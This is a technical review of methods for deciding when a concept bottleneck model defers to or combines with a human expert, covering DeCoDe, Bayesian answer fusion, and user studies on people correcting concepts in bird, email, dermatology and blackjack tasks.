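For each bird photograph, a Deferring CBM makes 113 separate decisions about whether to ask a person, while DeCoDe, which He and colleagues published in May 2025, makes only one. It predicts the concepts, and a selector uses them to decide whether the model, the birder, or a module that merges their answers will name the species. The name is short for "defer and complement", where "complement" means merging the two answers.

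### One decision for the whole case

DeCoDe uses both explicit concepts, which are named and labelled as usual, and implicit concepts, which are extra features without names or labels that can hold any other information that helps identify the species. This design comes from *The Decoupling Concept Bottleneck Model*, which proves that a concept list with too little information can distort both the concepts and the labels. The implicit features hold the missing information separately from the explicit concepts.

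The selector is a small network that uses the concept-level input to give each of the three routes a share, with the shares adding up to 1. For the shaded song sparrow, it might give 0.25 to the model, 0.30 to the birder and 0.45 to both. The birder then names the species, and the merging module computes the final answer from the birder's label and the model's prediction.

A good merging module should combine the model's probabilities with the person's answer as Bayes' rule does. Suppose the model gives "chipping sparrow" a probability of 0.6 and "song sparrow" 0.3, and the birder says "song sparrow". If this birder says so for 80% of song sparrows and 10% of chipping sparrows, song sparrow scores 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and chipping sparrow scores 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so the module should choose song sparrow. If the birder instead says "song sparrow" for 45% of chipping sparrows, chipping sparrow's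 score rises to 0.27 and the module should choose it. The calculation assumes that, for a given species, the birder's mistakes don't depend on the model's.

Charusaie, Jafari Fesharaki and Samadi (2024), in *Defer-and-Fusion*, had already built a three-way choice of this kind for a single expert. The closest relative of DeCoDe is LECODU, from Zhang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Complement and to Defer to Multiple Users*. Its selector takes the image as input, and with three people available it has seven options: the model alone, the model with one, two or three people, or one, two or three people without the model. Training minimises

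error of the final answer + λ · number of human answers.

LECODU did best with an average of about 0.2 to 0.4 human answers per image, although it could have used three.

DeCoDe's loss also weighs accuracy against human effort, but only one person takes part. Deferring and merging therefore take the same effort, since each needs one answer from that person. A perfect merging module would make deferral unnecessary, since it could copy the person's answer whenever that was best, but trained modules are imperfect. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts*, removed each route in turn from a similar system. The table shows average accuracy across all coverage levels, in percent.

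| Dataset | All three routes | Without deferral | Without merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy photographs, simulated experts | 93.57 | 92.80 | 92.37 |
| Mouse bone images, real annotators | 85.27 | 84.45 | 84.05 |

Each route was worth about one percentage point.

### The rule that sets the targets

To train the selector, He and colleagues assign each training case a correct route. This is the model if the model is right, the person if only the person is right, and both otherwise. The table applies this rule to the four combinations of the model and the person each being right or wrong. The percentages are estimates based on the accuracy of the underlying concept model (80.9% on CUB and 35.3% on the CelebA faces) and on the assumption that the person's mistakes are independent of the model's.

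| Model | Person | Target route | CUB, person wrong 10% | CUB, person wrong 50% | CelebA, person wrong 10% | CelebA, person wrong 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | model | 73 | 40 | 32 | 18 |
| right | wrong | model | 8 | 40 | 4 | 18 |
| wrong | right | person | 17 | 10 | 58 | 32 |
| wrong | wrong | both | 2 | 10 | 6 | 32 |

The rule picks the model whenever the model and the person would both be right, so it saves labour even before the cost term applies. But it also creates a strong bias towards the model. In a group of photographs that look alike to the selector, the model might be right 60% of the time and the birder 95%. The target would then be the model for 60% of the photographs, the birder for about 38% and both for 2%. A selector that learned only from these targets would choose the model for the whole group and make 40 mistakes per 100 photographs, whereas the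 birder would make 5. The Deferring CBM's rule would defer to the birder on these photographs at any λ below 0.35.

This happens in every group where the model is right at least half the time, however good the person is. The cost and accuracy terms may change this. The bias would also disappear if the concepts showed exactly which photographs the model gets wrong, but then the model could probably have got those photographs right.

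### What two wrong answers can teach

The combined route is the target only when the model and the person are both wrong. On CUB with a good birder, this happens in about 2% of cases, or roughly 115 of the 5,994 training photographs, an average of less than one per species.

With a yes-or-no label, the model and the person agree whenever both are wrong, and the correct answer is the opposite. A merging module trained only on such cases could learn to contradict them whenever they agree. This would be dangerous in use because the selector can't tell in advance that both will be wrong, so it would send the module many cases where the agreed answer is correct.

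With 200 species there is more to learn. The right answer may be the model's second choice, or the birder may regularly say "song sparrow" for Lincoln's sparrows, in which case that answer is useful evidence that the bird may be a Lincoln's sparrow. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) applies this idea to numerical predictions. Ordinary deferral uses the expert's answer unchanged, while the new method learns to correct it, which is easy if the expert always overestimates by a tenth.

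Combining the person's and the model's judgments can also give the correct answer when each alone would be wrong. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) describe a disease that affects one person in a thousand. The doctor and the model each flag 70% of sick patients and 1% of healthy ones, independently of each other. One flag makes the disease only 6.5% likely, but two make it 83.1% likely. If both flagged a patient but each had to choose the more probable diagnosis alone, both would say "healthy" and would probably be wrong.

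A merging module can find such cases only if it receives the hints. LECODU's module gets the model's full probabilities but only a label from each person, so the doctor's suspicion is lost. Asking people for probabilities, as Collins and colleagues did, would preserve it.

Training the module on every case would avoid the worst of these problems, because the training data would include many examples in which exactly one of the two answers is right. But the selector's targets would still send the module only the cases that both the model and the person get wrong. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues don't use fixed targets. They calculate the loss of each route, including merging, on each training case and weight it by the share the selector gives that route. The selector can then learn to merge when merging gives the best answer, whether or not the model or the person was right alone.

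### Results with simulated people

He et al. tested DeCoDe on CUB, the Derm7pt skin lesions and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The simulated person gave wrong labels between 10% and 50% of the time. They compared DeCoDe with the model alone, the person alone, several learning-to-defer methods, and a version of DeCoDe that could only choose between the model and the person.

DeCoDe was the most accurate in most comparisons at the same level of human effort, and its lead grew as the person took part in more cases. There were two exceptions, both with the most reliable person:

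- On CUB, a baseline called L2D-REAL was slightly ahead while the person handled few cases. He and colleagues suspect that their own loss puts too much emphasis on cheap deferrals.
- On Derm7pt, DeCoDe was competitive with the best baselines but had no clear lead.

The two-way version did reasonably well when it rarely deferred to the person, but much worse as the person's labels became less accurate. This is expected, because a system that defers every bird to someone who is right half the time is only 50% accurate, well below the model's own 80.9%. A merging module can still use the model's prediction.

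The benefit of merging the model's answer with such a person's depends on which wrong answers the simulation produces. If the mistakes are spread evenly over the other 199 species, the person names any particular wrong species only about once in 400 photographs, so an answer the person and the model agree on is right about 99.9% of the time. But real birders and models both confuse birds that look alike. Both may mistake a shaded song sparrow for a chipping sparrow, and their agreement is then much weaker evidence that the answer is right. If the simulation spreads mistakes evenly, DeCoDe's results would overstate what it could gain from real people with the same error rate.

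Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues give another reason for caution with curves of accuracy against human effort. Researchers often draw these curves by ranking all the test cases by the selector's score and moving a threshold along the ranking. A working system can't do this, because it has to decide on each case as it arrives. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues also trained their method for 20% and for 60% coverage, and the two versions produced quite different curves on the same colon tissue images, so anyone comparing methods this way could pick the curve that makes a method look better.

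### Good concepts and poor answers on CelebA

The table shows the accuracy of the underlying concept model, in percent, before anyone helps it.

| Dataset | Concepts right | Labels right |
|---|---|---|
| CUB | 96.9 | 80.9 |
| Derm7pt | 80.9 | 78.9 |
| CelebA | 90.7 | 35.3 |

The design of the CelebA task helps explain the result. Of the dataset's 40 attributes, *Concept Embedding Models* (2022) uses the eight most evenly split between "yes" and "no". The eight answers, read as a binary number, form the label, giving 256 possible classes. The model has only six of the eight as concepts, so the concept set is incomplete by design. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found only 230 of the classes in the training images, some far more common than others.

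Part of the gap arises because the label is right only if all eight attributes are right. If each of the six concepts is right 90.7% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all six are right for 0.907⁶ = 56% of faces. Label accuracy could therefore not go much above 56% even if the model always predicted the two missing attributes correctly.

The missing attributes account for the rest. If two attributes were evenly split and the model had no information about them, it would guess both correctly a quarter of the time, giving a label accuracy of about 14%. The model reached 35.3%, so it must have got some information about them, either from the implicit features or from attributes that tend to occur together, but far from enough. A model can have high average concept accuracy and still give poor answers, both because small errors accumulate and because the concept list leaves out something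 the answer depends on.

He et al. say that DeCoDe recognises when concepts are insufficient and hands those cases over. The CelebA results are weak evidence for this, because the model was wrong on 65% of faces, while even the worst simulated person was right half the time. A selector could therefore learn to involve the person for almost every face without recognising anything about a particular one.

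At every noise level, DeCoDe was the only method that kept improving on CelebA as the person took part more. The deferring baselines levelled off or declined. This is surprising if their classifiers were as weak as DeCoDe's, because handing randomly chosen faces to whichever is more accurate, the classifier or the person, should raise accuracy. Perhaps the baselines' classifiers, which did not have to base their predictions on six concepts, were more accurate to begin with.

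### A selector that works from concepts

He and colleagues also compared a selector that takes concepts as input with one that takes images, on CUB and with a person who was right 70% of the time. The image selector was slightly better when the person took part in few cases. As the person took part in more, the concept selector became more accurate overall and more stable.

An ideal image selector could never do worse than a concept selector, because the concepts are themselves predicted from the image. But the concept selector probably has an easier task, since its input is short and a value near 0.5 directly shows that the model's prediction is uncertain. If the simulated person was equally accurate on every photograph, the selector only had to learn when the model was uncertain.

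To show what drives the choice, He and colleagues averaged the concept values for each route, weighting each photograph by its share for that route. Concepts that the model predicted confidently and that separate species well stood out on the model's route, and visually obvious concepts stood out on the routes that involve a person.

These averages show which birds take each route, but not why. Suppose a test set has 100 sparrows, 90 of them with striped chests, and 100 gulls with none. A selector that ignores stripes sends 50 sparrows and 10 gulls to the birder because their beaks are hard to make out. If the 50 sparrows are typical, 45 of them have stripes, so the average for "striped chest" is 0.75 on the birder's route and 0.32 on the model's. The heatmap would make stripes look important, but a counterfactual test on the chest value would show that it doesn't affect the route. Any part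 of the choice that depends on the implicit features would remain hidden, because those features have no names.

*Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) goes further by making the rule itself readable. A decision tree branches on the concepts and either gives an answer or defers, so a user can follow the branches that led to either outcome. The tree defers to a black-box model, but the same structure could route cases to a birder instead.

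### The person answers the task question

In DeCoDe, the birder names the species but doesn't correct concepts such as whether the chest is striped. A wrong concept value therefore stays wrong even when the final answer is right. Similarly, a doctor may find that the concepts contradict a corrected diagnosis.

DeCoDe also requires someone who can answer the task question. A person who recognises stripes but not sparrows can help a Deferring CBM but not DeCoDe. The CelebA label is an extreme case because it combines eight attributes into one number between 0 and 255, so the person would have to judge all eight. Someone who is right about each 95% of the time would get 0.95⁸ = 66% of the labels right, assuming independent errors. Asking about single attributes would be more natural, although a Deferring CBM couldn't ask about the two that are missing from its concept list.

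In return, the workload is much easier to predict. Each photograph needs at most one answer, and the birder doesn't spend time on concepts that don't affect the species prediction.

People can still correct concepts in DeCoDe, separately from the routing. He et al. demonstrate both ordinary interventions and "backward rectification", in which a user supplies the correct label and the model revises the concepts that don't fit it. A birder's species answer could in principle trigger rectification. This should work well on CUB, because each species has one standard concept list. But if the birder named the wrong species, rectification would turn correct concepts into wrong ones.

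### When the person sees the model's answer

A merging module combines answers that the model and the person gave separately. Hospitals and companies often use a simpler method, in which the person sees the model's answer and then decides. Amin and colleagues analysed when this does harm.

The central quantity is overlap, the share of the model's evidence that the person already has. The analysis assumes that the person knows how accurate the model is but treats its answer as independent evidence, a mistake known as correlation neglect. For example, if a birder and a model both identify a sparrow by its shaded chest, a birder who treats the model's agreement as independent evidence is partly counting the same observation twice.

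The mathematics covers numerical estimates, for example of a bird's wing length. Precision is 1 divided by the variance of the error, so a higher precision means a better estimate. Let P be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, H the precision of the person's evidence, A that of the model's, and o the overlap. With T = P + H + A, the average squared error of a person who sees the model's answer and ignores the overlap is

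1 / T + 2 · o · A / T².

Without overlap, the second term is zero and the person combines the evidence perfectly. The table shows average squared errors for P = H = 1 and an overlap of two thirds. The right-hand column shows the errors when someone combines the same evidence and allows correctly for the overlap.

| Model's precision | Person alone | Person shown the model's answer | Model alone | Ideal combination |
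|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | **0.500** | 0.510 | 0.769 | 0.491 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | **0.481** | 0.500 | 0.455 |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.456 | **0.417** | 0.415 |

Bold marks the best practical choice in each row. Seeing a weak model's answer makes the person slightly less accurate, because it adds little new evidence and the person counts the shared evidence twice. When the model is as good as the person, showing its answer helps. When the model is better, the best practical choice is to use the model alone, although the ideal combination of the two is still slightly more accurate.

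Showing the answer always helps if the overlap is below one half. Above that, it helps only if A is greater than (P + H)(2o − 1), which is 0.67 in this example. Once the overlap exceeds ½ + H / (2(P + H)), which is 0.75 here, showing the answer is never the best of the three practical choices, and either the person or the model should decide alone.

This result is worrying for a birder who looks at the same photograph as the model, since the two share most of their evidence. Amin and colleagues suggest training models to predict what people miss. They also expect that better interfaces or user training would help. A merging module can instead learn from past cases how often the model and the person make the same mistake.

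It can do so only while people answer without seeing the model's prediction. If a hospital starts showing doctors the prediction, their answers change, and the old records no longer describe them. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) therefore extends the choice between predicting and deferring to include experts who receive guidance from a model. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, train a system to choose both the expert and the information that the expert sees. They show that simply adding a loss for choosing the expert to a loss for choosing the information can lead to the wrong decisions. Their method learns how often an expert is wrong without advice, and how each kind of advice changes the error, both in cases the expert would have got right alone and in cases the expert would have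 got wrong. It can also learn from records that include only some kinds of advice.

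## User studies: do people correct the right concepts unprompted?

In CooP, the Deferring CBM, DeCoDe and the experiments with simulated experts, a program decides when a person steps in. Two research teams have tested whether real people notice and correct wrong concepts without being asked. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 705 people in total. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports two smaller ones with 116 in total.

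### Fraudulent emails and two kinds of sparrow

In Bogani and colleagues' first experiment, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent or legitimate. In the second, 342 people decided whether a photograph showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. Each person classified ten items in one of four groups:

- The no-support group saw only the email or photograph.
- The label-only group also saw the model's answer.
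- The fixed-concepts group saw the answer and the model's values for six concepts.
- The editable-concepts group could also click on a concept to switch it between present and absent, and see whether the model's answer changed.

The email concepts, such as "time pressure" and "operational tone", are more subjective than the sparrow concepts, which were visible features such as "striped chest" and "white throat". When two of the researchers labelled the emails independently, they agreed on only 74% of the concept values, compared with 90% for the sparrows. Because CUB includes labels for features hidden in the photograph, Bogani and colleagues chose photographs that showed every relevant body part and checked the concept labels by hand.

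The models' real accuracy was 92.3% on emails and 81.4% on sparrows, but everyone received eight items that the model got right and two that it got wrong, so the people with support worked with a model that was 80% accurate.

Nothing in the interface pointed people to a particular concept, but the instructions asked the editable-concepts group to adjust any feature they disagreed with, even when they accepted the model's answer. A busy doctor would probably get less encouragement to make corrections.

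### Missed errors and mistaken changes

The table shows what the editable-concepts group did.

| | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong concept values that people changed | 22% | 33% |
| Correct concept values that people changed | 9% | 5% |
| People who never changed a concept | 31 of 87 | 30 of 86 |
| Average number of changes per person | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| Final answers right on items with a change | 82% | 88% |
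| Final answers right on items without a change | 83% | 79% |

People changed wrong values more often than correct ones, so they were not clicking at random. But they left 78% of the wrong email values and 67% of the wrong sparrow values unchanged. This is only partly because a third of the group never clicked. Those who did changed only about 34% of the wrong email values and 51% of the wrong sparrow values.

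Such changes improve a concept list only if enough of its values were wrong. If 20 of 100 sparrow values are wrong, then at these rates people fix 6.6 and add 4.0 new errors, which leaves 17.4 wrong. If only 10 are wrong, they fix 3.3 and add 4.5, which leaves 11.2. The changes break even when about 13% of sparrow values or 29% of email values are wrong, so they would make the list worse if the concept predictor were right 95% of the time.

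This calculation probably overstates the damage. Bogani and colleagues counted whether a person changed a concept at least once, so the figures can include changes that the person then undid. They also invited people to explore how the answer would change. On the emails, some changes to "correct" values may have been reasonable disagreements about whether a message conveys time pressure.

### Seeing concepts and changing them

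The next table gives the percentage of people's final answers that were right.

| Group | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| No support | 76 | 73 |
| Label only | 81 | 79 |
| Fixed concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Editable concepts | 83 | 83 |

On emails, people did better with any of the three kinds of support than with none, and the three did not differ significantly overall. But on the emails that the model got wrong, people in the fixed-concept group were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% in the label-only group. On sparrows, both concept groups did significantly better than people without support, and the label-only group did not. However, neither concept group did significantly better than the label-only group.

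Editable concepts did not significantly beat fixed ones in either experiment. Bogani and colleagues nevertheless conclude that interactivity in particular can improve accuracy. The group averages support a more modest claim, that seeing concepts can help people who would otherwise work alone.

Even that benefit may not come from the model's concept values. The instructions for both concept groups listed which features suggest which species, such as a striped chest for a Savannah sparrow, while the other two groups got only three example photographs of each species. Participants with the list could look for stripes without any help from the model. A fifth group with the list but no model would have separated the effect of the list from the effect of the concept values.

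Support also seemed to lower people's accuracy when the model was wrong. On correctly classified sparrows, it raised their accuracy from 74% to between 85% and 90%. On the misclassified ones, the overall figures imply that people without support were right roughly 69% of the time, compared with 55% for the label-only group and 50% for the fixed-concepts group. The editable-concepts group reached 60%. None of these differences was significant after correction for multiple tests, but their direction suggests that the model's output sometimes led people to abandon a right answer.

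### Why changes went with better answers only for sparrows

People were right about 88% of the sparrows whose concepts they had changed, compared with 79% of the others. There was no such difference for emails. Bogani and colleagues suggest that correction helps when people find the task hard and the concepts easy to judge.

Their supplement contains a further explanation. Given the true concept values, the sparrow model named all 59 test birds correctly, up from 81.4% with its own concept predictions. The email model got about 93% right with the true values, barely above its usual 92.3%. Correcting every email concept perfectly could therefore have improved the model's accuracy only slightly, whether people chose the corrections themselves or the model requested them.

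People may also have changed concepts mainly on easy birds. If the stripes are obvious, a person can both correct "striped chest" and name the species. The difference of nine percentage points would then partly reflect how easy the photographs were.

Self-selection is a bigger problem for another result. When Bogani and colleagues left out the people who never changed a concept, accuracy in the editable-concepts group rose to 86% on sparrows, significantly above the label-only group (p = 0.049). But this removes the least active third of the editable-concepts group and no one from the label-only group. They acknowledge the problem, but reply that the same exclusion brought no comparable improvement on emails.

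Their own tables weaken that reply. The tables give accuracy as odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. On emails, the odds in the editable-concepts group were 1.65 times those in the no-support group before the exclusion and 2.04 times after it, a rise of 24%. On sparrows, the ratio rose 36%, from 1.98 to 2.69. Corrections could barely improve the email model, so the rise on emails probably reflects a more motivated group of people. The same could be true of much of the rise on sparrows.

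The sparrow experiment also lost 38% of its recruits, mostly because they failed attention checks, while the email experiment lost 9%. Of the 196 who failed a check, 130 were in the no-support group and 9 in the editable-concepts group. The people left in the no-support group may have been unusually careful, in which case the experiment understates the benefit of support. Bogani and colleagues assigned the first 400 recruits at random and the last 151 to whichever groups were short of people, but the results were the same for the first 400 alone.

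### Trust

After the ten items, the people with support rated the model on eight statements. Overall trust did not differ significantly between the groups in either experiment. The statement that stood out was that the system can do the task better than a novice, which people who had changed concepts rated lower than the label-only group did. Their median rating was 4 out of 7 on sparrows, compared with 5 in the label-only group, and 3.5 on emails, compared with 4. Finding mistakes may have lowered their opinion of the model, or people who already doubted it may have been more willing to change its concepts.

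People's confidence in their own answers was the same in all four email groups. On sparrows, it was higher with editable concepts than with no support.

Bogani and colleagues also looked at people's behaviour on sparrows that the model had classified correctly. People seemed to reject the right answer more often when more of the displayed concepts were wrong, but only if they could not edit the concepts. The trends with fixed and editable concepts differed significantly (p = 0.042), although neither was clearly different from zero by itself. If the pattern is real, being able to fix a wrong concept may keep people from rejecting a correct answer because of it.

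### Dermatologists and blackjack players

Furby and colleagues' first experiment involved 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each diagnosed ten skin photographs as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model used 22 concepts and was right about seven of the ten. Participants could use a slider to set each concept to any value between 0 and 1.

In the second experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played 15 games of blackjack. From the second game on, a model suggested moves based on concepts such as the total of the player's hand. Half of the players had a model that found the best move 98.9% of the time in tests, and the other half had a deliberately weakened model that found it 81.3% of the time. Only 52 of the players had sliders.

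| | Dermatology | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|
| People who could change concepts | 12 | 52 |
| People who did | 7 | 23 |
| Changes in total | 93 | 243 |
| Classed as error corrections | 48 | 83 |
| Classed as feature adjustments | 45 | 160 |
| Changes that altered the model's answer | 14 | 29 |

A change counted as an error correction if the person moved that concept only once and ended within 0.1 of either end of the slider. All other changes, including small or repeated ones, counted as feature adjustments. These categories describe how people moved the slider, whether or not the model had been wrong, so they do not give rates of missed and mistaken corrections. They suggest that people often use concepts to find out how a model works. Two of the dermatology participants made almost 60 of the 93 changes.

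People's changes made the concept values more accurate, or no worse, in dermatology and with the weakened blackjack model. Over the games, blackjack players changed fewer of the correctly predicted concepts but kept changing incorrectly predicted ones at a steady rate.

Better concepts did not significantly improve final answers. The dermatology participants who changed concepts got 78.6% of diagnoses right, compared with 78.0% for those who did not (p = 0.46). With so few people, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference. Blackjack players who changed concepts did slightly better than players who had sliders and left them alone, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.195). Just displaying the concepts did improve play compared with showing only the suggested move (p = 0.042). This fits Bogani and colleagues' results, where the observed benefit came before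 anyone changed anything.

Furby and colleagues also argue that interventions kept the doctors from trusting the model too much. Where the doctors changed no concepts, they agreed with the model's diagnosis 82% of the time, although it was right only 70% of the time. Where they changed concepts, they had agreed with its first diagnosis 66% of the time. But this compares 88 photograph readings with 32 others, and the doctors may have changed concepts because they already disagreed with the model.

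Bogani and colleagues criticise the design because the blackjack groups had only 13 people each and the game is unlike the tasks for which people usually build concept bottleneck models. They add that sliders suit yes-or-no concepts badly, since it is unclear what 0.6 means for "the dealer's card is worth 10". They also note that the dermatology experiment had no group without support and no group shown only the model's diagnosis, so it cannot separate the effects of the label, the concepts and the sliders.

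They also object, correctly, that the blackjack experiment had no group that played without the model throughout. But every player played the first game without it, and accuracy was 74.4% in those games, compared with 83.6% afterwards. Practice could explain part of the difference.

### What follows for a model that asks

People in the sparrow experiment could see the photograph and all six concept values, but they left two thirds of the wrong values unchanged. Requests from the model might have drawn their attention to these errors, which is a reason to let the model request help. People also made mistaken changes, which is a reason to model their accuracy, because a request about a feature that people misjudge would add errors.

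Neither study tested either remedy. Every model waited for people to act, so the results do not show that requests would improve accuracy. The rates in the first table also do not measure how often people would be wrong when answering a request. People who change a concept unasked have usually noticed something, but a request also requires an answer from people who have noticed nothing. They might guess, or they might look more carefully than usual.

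Some evidence comes from systems that hand over whole cases. *Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 196 participants, who performed better and were more satisfied when an AI model chose which cases to give them, whether or not they knew about the delegation. *Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI* describes an image experiment in which the best results came from an AI that delegated when it was uncertain. People who chose what to delegate did worse because they misjudged which images were hard. The same misjudgement could explain why people leave wrong concepts uncorrected.

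However, choosing which cases people see can change how accurately they judge them. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) had 226 people each classify 150 galaxies as smooth or non-smooth. People got 72% of the smooth galaxies right when half of the images were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were. People may expect a mixture of answers and start to doubt themselves after a long run of the same one, although Pesenti and colleagues do not consider that explanation settled. A Deferring CBM that asked about "striped chest" mainly on striped birds could have the same effect, making the birder less accurate than in the training records.

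In *Visual Recognition with Humans in the Loop*, Branson and colleagues' bird system combined a classifier with people's imperfect answers about single features. According to *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (2016), the system assumed that people's error rates do not depend on the image and that their answers are independent of one another. Learned deferral allows error rates to vary with the image.

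*Interactive Classification by Asking Informative Questions* (Yu, Chen et al., 2019) is a closer test with real people. Participants saw a bird from CUB and described it in writing. The system, which never received the image, either named a species or asked about a feature, choosing the question whose answer should most reduce its uncertainty. It was right 20% of the time from the description alone and 37% after five questions. When a trained controller decided when to stop, accuracy reached 45% with fewer than three questions on average.

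This shows that real people's answers to well-chosen questions can help a system a great deal. But the system could learn about the bird only from the participant, so it had no image-based prediction that a wrong answer might spoil. Yu and colleagues tested random questions only on a simulated user, where they barely helped. No published study appears to have compared a concept bottleneck model that asks real people about selected concepts with one that lets them choose the concepts.

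### An experiment that would settle it

Such an experiment could use 20 bird photographs with six concepts each, which makes 120 concept values per person. Every participant would check 24 of these values and mark each concept as present or absent. Only the method for choosing the 24 would vary.

| Group | How the 24 values are chosen | What a lead over the row above would show |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted correction | the participant picks them | – |
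| Random requests | by chance | people choose worse than chance |
| Uncertainty-based requests | the model's least certain values | the model's doubt is a useful guide |
| Learned deferral | the largest estimated lead of people over the model | modelling people's mistakes adds something |

A fifth group should choose how many concepts to correct, as in Bogani and colleagues' experiments. If the first group did better than this one, the quota would be helping, perhaps by making people check the concepts.

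Learned deferral needs records of human answers. Collecting enough from each participant would take too long, so other people from the same population could label a training set first. The photographs should include some features that people judge badly and the model judges well, and some where the reverse is true. If people were equally accurate on everything, learned deferral and the uncertainty rule would pick the same values. The study also needs verified concept values for each photograph and a task predictor that does better when given correct concepts, which the email model did not.

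The main result should be the accuracy of the model's species prediction after the 24 answers. Bogani and colleagues measured people's own final choice, which also reflects what they learned from reading the concept list. Recording both would separate that learning from the answers' effect on the model, and recording the time taken would show whether the 24 answers took the same effort in every group.

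All the groups should see the model's current values, since the unprompted group can't look for errors without them. Seeing the values may pull people towards the model's prediction. Pesenti and colleagues cite an earlier study of deferred cases in which displaying the prediction had that effect. A follow-up could hide the values from the groups that receive requests.

The experiment would have to be larger than the existing ones. Suppose uncertainty-based requests lead to 80% accuracy and learned deferral to 84%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the experiment would need about 1,440 classified birds per group, or 72 people with 20 birds each, if the results are independent. If results from the same person have a modest correlation of 0.05, each group would need about 140 people. The sparrow experiment by Bogani and colleagues had about 86 people per group, with ten birds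 each.
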